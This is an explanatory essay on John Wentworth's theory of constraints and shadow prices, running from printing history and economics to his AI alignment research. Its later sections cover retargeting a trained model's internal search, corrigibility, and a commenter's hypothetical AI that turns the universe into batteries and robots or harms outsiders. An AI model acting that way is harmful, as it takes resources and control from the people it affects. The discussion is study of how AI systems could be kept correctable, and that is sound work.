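Commenters raised several other explanations. One pointed out that Gutenberg's real advance was a hand mould for casting type in lead. Earlier type, which craftsmen carved from wood or shaped from bronze or ceramic, was expensive and wore out quickly, so printing with it did not beat copying by hand. On this account, insight was the limit after all. Another noted that Chinese has so many characters that movable type is less efficient, and that Europeans went without paper for centuries because they didn't know how to make it. A price shift may itself result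 from an earlier discovery. That possibility weakens the contrast between prices and insight, but not the claim that an invention can wait for prices to change.

Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, supports Wentworth's general approach but not his particular hypothesis. Using an economic model, Angeles shows that China's script gave commercial printers good reason to prefer carved blocks to movable type. His simulations also predict the special circumstances in which Chinese printers did use movable type. So the printers were responding to costs, as Wentworth would expect, but the script can explain their choice even without a shortage of capital. Angeles adds that block printing would not have made printing more expensive, so it can't explain why China produced fewer books than Europe.

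Evidence from a later period bears on the wage half of Wentworth's price test. According to *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, the historian Robert Allen found that around 1700 wages in most of Europe were similar to China's, while British wages were unusually high. Printers on the European continent had used movable type for some 250 years by then. If continental wages were also similar to China's in the earlier period, any difference would have to come from the price of capital, and the test would depend on interest rates and returns on investment.

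One commenter objected that constraints explain differences between societies only if the societies share an aim such as growth. He cited Karl Popper's account of Sparta, whose rulers valued stability and tried to prevent economic growth, and said that a Chinese government had once burned its large ships for fear that foreign trade would unsettle the country. The mathematics supports his point, because a shadow price measures progress toward a particular goal, so another sheep would have no value to a ruler who wants fewer books.

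### Building a worldview from one constraint

Wentworth turned the China example into a general procedure. The analyst picks a resource that many industries use, such as capital, energy, transport or fertile land, and works out what would happen if it became scarcer or more plentiful: which technologies people would adopt, how prices would move and which other constraints would become taut. The analyst then compares these results with real prices and technologies. As a check, the analyst looks for the same pattern in many industries, since a general shortage of capital should not leave one trade with many machines and another with none. If the pattern holds, it can support predictions about new inventions and businesses.

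Wentworth applies the procedure to coordination in *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*. Managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers spend much of their time getting other people to work together, and they are typically very well paid. Google and Uber make money by matching people with what they are looking for. He reads these earnings as the market price of loosening a taut constraint on coordination. He thinks this constraint became tauter over the past fifty years because cheap travel and communication greatly increased the number of people anyone could deal with, while human brains stayed much the same. He predicts that a freelancer will usually earn more by getting better at finding clients than by getting better at the craft.

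Wentworth picked the occupations that came to mind, which weakens the evidence. Receptionists and dispatchers also coordinate people all day, usually for modest pay. A reviewer of the essay suggested other reasons for the high earnings, including risk, unpleasant work, and access to credentials, contacts or money that few people have. If those explain the pay, a freelancer who studies marketing may not earn much more.

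### When goods become free

Wentworth's essay on material abundance shows how loosening one constraint makes another taut. It retells a 1958 science fiction story in which two machines appear outside a city hall. Each can copy any object, including the other machine. Within hours nobody lacks material goods, but business carries on. A grocer realises that people who can copy pheasant won't buy beans, so he plans a shop that stocks one of every fancy food in the world.

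The table of books shows this on a small scale, since raising the time available for copying from 90 days to 210 makes time slack and sheep taut. Wentworth argues that something similar is happening in rich economies, where manufacturing costs have fallen for two centuries and status makes up a growing share of what people pay for. A machine could copy a college diploma but not the achievement behind it, and a badge is worth little if everyone has one. He expects people to compete harder for status and businesses to lobby for rules that keep some things artificially scarce. A partial remedy is to form more subcultures, because someone with no standing among economists can still be admired by baristas.

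Several readers said they would stop working if they owned such a machine. One pointed to retirees and to people who save enough to leave their jobs early. They have a point, since the status constraint is taut only for people who want more status. Wentworth's claim that something will always be scarce can be true of an economy without being true of everyone in it. Another reader noticed that a copied loaf is as old as the original, so someone would still have to bake fresh bread.

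### Choosing what to loosen

A shadow price gives the benefit of loosening a constraint by one unit, but not the effort it takes. As with the parts of a computer program, a smaller gain can be the better choice if it takes much less work, so the tautest constraint isn't always the best place to start. In the aspirin reaction that stops early, an extra mole of acid adds about 16 times as much aspirin as an extra mole of anhydride. If the acid cost 20 times as much per mole, the anhydride would be the better purchase.

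Taut constraints may also be unusually hard to loosen, because the reward has already attracted other people, who may have made the easy improvements. A high price can persist because nobody knows how to lower it. By Wentworth's own account, many people had failed at the same problems before Edison and the Wright brothers solved them.

A solution can also introduce new constraints. When a reader asked whether a banker could have made a fortune in capital-starved China, Wentworth replied that it depends on why capital was scarce. Banks help if savers and borrowers can't find one another, but not if population growth consumes every surplus or lenders can't enforce contracts. Banking needs enforceable contracts and people with money to lend, and it will spread only if those are easier to obtain than capital was. He thought China almost certainly knew how to run banks but used them less than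 Europe did.

Constraints are hardest to deal with when they interact. An engineer who works on distributed systems (programs that run across many computers) agreed that a single bottleneck often limits such a system, but he described two services that send work back and forth. Enlarging whichever one looks like the bottleneck makes the other look like the bottleneck. The interaction between the services limits the system, so a separate shadow price for each would be misleading. He compared his job to a vet's rather than a mechanic's, because he can't model all the interactions and has to rely on rougher methods. Wentworth replied that an early draft of the exercises had covered how to find constraints that are only loosely connected, but the subject quickly expanded to include the whole skill of building models, so he limited the exercises to games.

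## Constraints in Wentworth's later work on search, agency and alignment

In February 2020, Wentworth extended his account of constraints from goods to knowledge. He starts with a story, possibly a legend, about the statistician Abraham Wald in the Second World War. Military commanders wanted to add armour where returning planes had the most bullet holes. Wald advised armouring the places with the fewest holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

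Wentworth treats theory and data as two inputs to an insight. In Wald's case, data was the taut constraint. People on the ground had to examine hundreds of planes after each mission and send their tallies to New York, whereas the theory probably took Wald a day at most. The internet has since made data easy to share, so Wentworth thinks theory is now the scarcer input in many fields. Biologists have huge collections of gene and protein measurements but struggle to turn them into cures. He would bet that all the data needed to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease was already online. One reader objected that even free data takes effort to use. The lack of a cure also doesn't show which constraint is taut, because it could mean that nobody has yet run the right experiments.

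Wentworth expected a shortage of theory to make another constraint tauter: people can't reliably buy expertise they lack. The commanders' plan looked so obvious that they had no reason to ask anyone about it. Consulting Wald was cheap, but when experts are expensive, people who don't know they need one will go without.

### Telling a machine what people want

A month later, in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth applied the idea to machines. The designer Don Norman once owned a refrigerator with one control for the freezer and another for the fresh food. Each control changed both temperatures, because the machine had only one thermostat and one cooling unit. Norman wanted to set the two temperatures independently, and Wentworth calls whatever translates what he wanted into settings the machine could use an interface. He takes the high pay of lawyers, tax accountants and programmers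 as a sign that interfaces to complex systems are scarce.

He sees AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, as a vastly harder version of Norman's problem. In *Alignment as Translation*, also from March 2020, he asks what would happen if computing power and information became free. Software could then predict the physical world in microscopic detail, but it would have no built-in concept of a tree or a cat, because it could model the atoms directly. The remaining constraint would be specifying what people want.

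Wentworth compares the task to teaching English to Korean speakers who don't know they are supposed to be learning a language. Pointing at trees and saying "tree" won't help until someone gets across the instruction to learn the language. Paying them for correct translations requires someone who can check the translations. An AI could eventually do most of the translating between human concepts and its own, but people would have to get the first instruction right themselves.

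Wentworth thought training on examples was unlikely to be enough. Language models trained on enormous numbers of examples have since learned to carry out a wide range of plain-English requests, so that approach has gone further than he expected. His remaining worry is rare failures. He debated these in the comments on *Alignment as Translation* with the writer of a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, who doubted that translation was the central problem. If it were, the writer argued, developers could make an AI act slowly and give it an undo button, which might remove about 95 percent of the problems. Wentworth replied that people will want AI for fast and irreversible actions, and that most of the value and risk lies in the remaining cases. A system that solved 95 percent of the problems might deliver only 10 percent of the value, and using it to improve itself might raise the 95 percent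 only to 96.

The writer answered that people could unplug the system whenever it went wrong and try again. Suppose it fails badly once in 10,000 uses. A tester who tries 1,000 cases has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, while a million uses would produce about a hundred. If the failures are botched spreadsheets, people can repair them and improve the system, but nobody gets a second attempt if one of them is an engineered virus. The disagreement is therefore about how bad a single failure can be, as well as how many failures remain.

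Another commenter expected an AI to understand the world at many levels at once, as people do, rather than in terms of atoms. Wentworth agreed that real systems often would, but said this makes translation easier only if the AI's concepts resemble human ones. He said the structure of the world would have to produce that resemblance, and most of his later research is about whether it does.

### Constraints as the walls of a maze

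Wentworth also came to describe constraints as the structure of a problem. In a comment on one of his essays about science, he compares constraints to the walls of a maze and designs to paths through it. Scientists look for walls, such as the gas law, which links a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Because of that law, an engineer who wants more pressure in a sealed tank of fixed size has to heat it. Engineers look for paths, and each working device shows scientists where there is no wall. An aeroplane that flies, for example, shows that no law forbids heavier-than-air flight.

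*Relaxation-Based Search* (2021) connects this picture to his economic essays. Wentworth says there that he had never properly explained why knowing what is scarce helps solve problems. He answers that a planner should deal with the taut constraints first. Someone visiting their parents at Christmas books the flights without planning how to reach the airport, because trains and taxis make that easy. Planning in the other order wastes work. A traveller with a $1,000 budget who chooses hotels before noticing that flights cost $800 will have to choose again.

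The order matters because the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of choices. A trip with ten choices and ten options for each has ten billion possible plans. A planner who settles the two hardest choices together and then takes the other eight one at a time considers at most 180 possibilities. The saving depends on the later choices fitting around the earlier ones. It disappears when everything interacts, as it did for the engineer whose two services kept passing work back and forth.

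When a field is unfamiliar, the planner first has to find out which constraints are taut. Wentworth suggests trying some crude ideas and seeing where they fail. To put an object into orbit without a big rocket, someone might propose a weather balloon or a very tall tower. Both could reach the edge of space, so height is a slack constraint. But the object would then fall back, because staying in orbit takes very high sideways speed. (Wentworth gives this as 32 times the speed of sound, but low orbit needs about 23 times the speed of sound at sea level, and 32 is closer to the speed needed to leave Earth altogether.) The next ideas should therefore be about speed. In an unfamiliar field, it can make sense to start with an easy part, since even a failed attempt gives information about what is hard.

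### How ignoring a constraint guides a search

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) extends the idea from planning advice to a theory of minds. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that can take many different goals and return a plan for each. He wrote the essay because many people pictured search as "babble and prune", generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones. A person planning a grocery trip instead looks for a gap in the calendar, picks a shop near wherever they will be, and then remembers that frozen food has to go straight home.

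To search efficiently, a solver needs heuristics, which are rough guides to where a good solution might lie. Wentworth's main example of a general way to produce them is problem relaxation, in which the solver ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, the solver ignores the walls. The shortest path to the exit is then a straight line, and the solver uses its length to judge which openings look promising.

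A\*, a standard method for finding routes, gives each place a score

*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the distance walked to get there and *h* is the straight-line distance still to go. The solver always continues from the place with the lowest score. Removing walls can only add routes, so the shortest route without walls is never longer than the shortest route with them. The score is therefore the least that any route through that place could total. Suppose a maze begins with a fork:

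| Place | Walked so far (metres) | Straight line to exit | Least possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East opening | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| West opening | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Junction beyond the east opening | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The solver goes east first. A wall then forces a detour to another junction, which raises the minimum length of the eastern route to 16 metres. A western route would take at least 18 metres even without walls, so the solver continues and reaches the exit after 16 metres without exploring the west. If the last corridor had been 9 metres long instead of 6, the eastern route would have been 19 metres, and the solver would have had to check the west as well.

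The shopper's method is looser. A time slot that looks fine in the calendar may not work for any shop, and choosing the time first isn't guaranteed to lead to the best plan.

Wentworth observes that both heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a crowded calendar should settle the time first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a film. Straight-line distance helps with road trips between most pairs of cities, though it would be a terrible guide in some mazes. He argues that this is because an environment has stable constraints, such as the laws of physics or the number of hours in a day, and the same few tend to be taut for many goals. A heuristic that keeps those constraints and drops the rest will be useful for all of those goals.

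One critic offered the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample to Wentworth's prediction. Stockfish's heuristics estimate whether a move helps to win. Most of them would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible, even though the board and the rules would be the same. However, Wentworth's prediction is about systems that face many goals, and chess programs are trained for only one.

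### Would training produce such a search?

Wentworth argues that trained systems will contain general-purpose search, first because training favors compact solutions. If a solution needs only some of a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the others can vary freely, so more settings of the network implement that solution and training is more likely to find it. Varied tasks also reward methods that work on all of them. Finally, solving a problem by search involves searching for solutions to its subproblems. For example, a route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and one process that accepts any destination is more compact than a separate process for each.

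Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training doesn't select for internal search, disputed the first step. If compact solutions were strongly favoured, he said, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed only a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even having half the parameters free would allow a very large set of solutions. Vendrov's evidence has also weakened, since models less than a tenth of GPT-3's size have outperformed it on most standard tests. Vendrov also thought the argument from recursion applied only to networks that run in loops, which the transformers behind most language models did not. Models that write out their reasoning and read it back now have a kind of loop. Even in 2022, Wentworth's essay moved Vendrov substantially toward expecting something like A\* inside trained systems.

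Thane Ruthenis argued that agents often meet situations for which they can't have memorised a response, and that when failure is fatal, this directly favours general problem-solving. Wentworth agreed that the argument was important and missing from the essay.

The most serious objection is that a capable system may do without a separate search process. Search takes a lot of computation, and training also rewards speed. A model might generate ten plans and pick the best, but owe most of its skill to how it generates them. Changing how it picks would then change little. Wentworth replied that he pictured a search that generates its own heuristics or draws on a shared library of general ones, and that forms many of its own subgoals, rather than a literal copy of A\*. That would put the skill inside the part that can take a new goal, but the reply restates his prediction more than it defends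 it. His case is about what training should favour, and only examining trained networks can show whether they work this way.

### Giving the search a new goal

If a model does contain such a search, Wentworth sees a way to align it, which he calls retargeting the search. Researchers would learn to read the model's internal concepts, find one that captures what people want, and make that the goal of the search. By the same reasoning, he warned that a system that had already learned many general heuristics might become much more capable very quickly once it learned to search.

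Commenters on Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research strategy, disagreed about whether retargeting makes sense. One argued that values are spread messily across a mind, so no small edit could replace them. Another replied that people can plan for goals they don't hold nearly as well as for their own, which suggests that their planning ability can be applied to almost any goal. The first commenter agreed that people can do this for perhaps ten minutes at a time, but doubted that it would last if someone were edited to work on one mathematical problem and left alone on an island for 50 years. That person would eventually wonder why they were still working on the problem, and removing their ability to ask would probably also damage the open-ended curiosity they needed to solve it.

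The example shows that a search can be easy to redirect even when the whole mind is not. Wentworth's argument from recursion supports only the claim about the search. A process that solves subproblems has to accept new goals constantly, but it gets them from the rest of the system, which may keep supplying its own goals.

### Goals that carry constraints

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, January 2025) uses constraints to distinguish two kinds of goal. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step toward something else. A person whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts afterwards. But if the oven melts while that person is out pursuing the instrumental goal of getting cocoa powder, they can't bake the cake. The instrumental goal therefore comes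 with unstated constraints against spoiling the other steps.

In a restaurant these constraints extend to dishes that nobody has ordered yet. A chef doesn't know what the next customers will want, and has to leave clean plates, counter space and ingredients for their orders. Colleagues also need to know where the eggs are, so the chef has to be predictable. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it and doesn't get in their way. They suggest building an AI whose top-level goals are all of the instrumental kind. Most goals need the same few resources, so an agent that didn't block access to them would rarely get in anyone's way.

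A commenter recast the idea in terms of prices, which brings it close to Wentworth's earlier account of shadow prices. Suppose spare eggs go into omelettes, and each omelette uses three eggs and earns the restaurant £9 after other costs. An egg is then worth £3. If adding two eggs to a cake raises its price by only £4, the restaurant loses £2, because those eggs would have earned £6 in omelettes, so the chef leaves them out. One of the authors welcomed this version and said he didn't particularly expect hard constraints. He hoped that many different top-level goals would lead to similar ways of dividing up resources, which an AI could respect as a kind of property rights.

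Another commenter predicted that such an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything. The author replied that the agent would do so only where this didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and would leave the machines available for them to use. After this explanation, the critic thought the idea promising, but still expected strict constraints to be either easy to get around or so tight that the agent could hardly act.

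The value of an egg also depends on whose orders count. The authors themselves acknowledge that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be quite willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. An egg can go into only one dish, so an AI that serves many people has to rank their claims on it, and it can't derive that ranking from knowing that everyone needs eggs.

### What Wentworth now calls the bottleneck

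In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth explains that he tries to work on what he calls robust bottlenecks, which show up along many different paths. If the final station in the two-route factory could handle only 15 of the 20 items an hour that reach it, widening either route would not increase output. A manager could work on the station without knowing which route would prove better.

In the 2025 update, Wentworth still considers natural abstraction the robust bottleneck in alignment. This is the idea that very different minds would arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. His standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions soon magnify any uncertainty about the molecules so much that only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict what the gas will do. A human and a superintelligence would have to use the same three quantities. If human values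 rest on such concepts, researchers might be able to find them inside an AI.

In 2023 and 2024 he worked mainly on natural latents, a mathematical description of such quantities. A natural latent can be worked out from many separate parts of a system, and it accounts for everything those parts reveal about one another. In 2025 he turned to finding the next step. He lists several open problems, including how to represent this information, what laws connect the high-level quantities, and how patterns in the world become patterns inside a trained network. If advanced AI arrives soon, he would hand some of the research to AI systems. He expects human understanding to remain the main limit even then, because people would have to tell real progress from work that only looks good.

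Several commenters doubted that abstraction is the right target. One argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different design might never form them. That commenter also thought Wentworth was generalising from too few cases, and recommended studying many particular words and concepts before attempting a theory. Another compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for one for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. If that comparison is right, natural abstraction is more like the program with twenty equally slow parts, where no single improvement makes much difference, than like the bottleneck on a production line.
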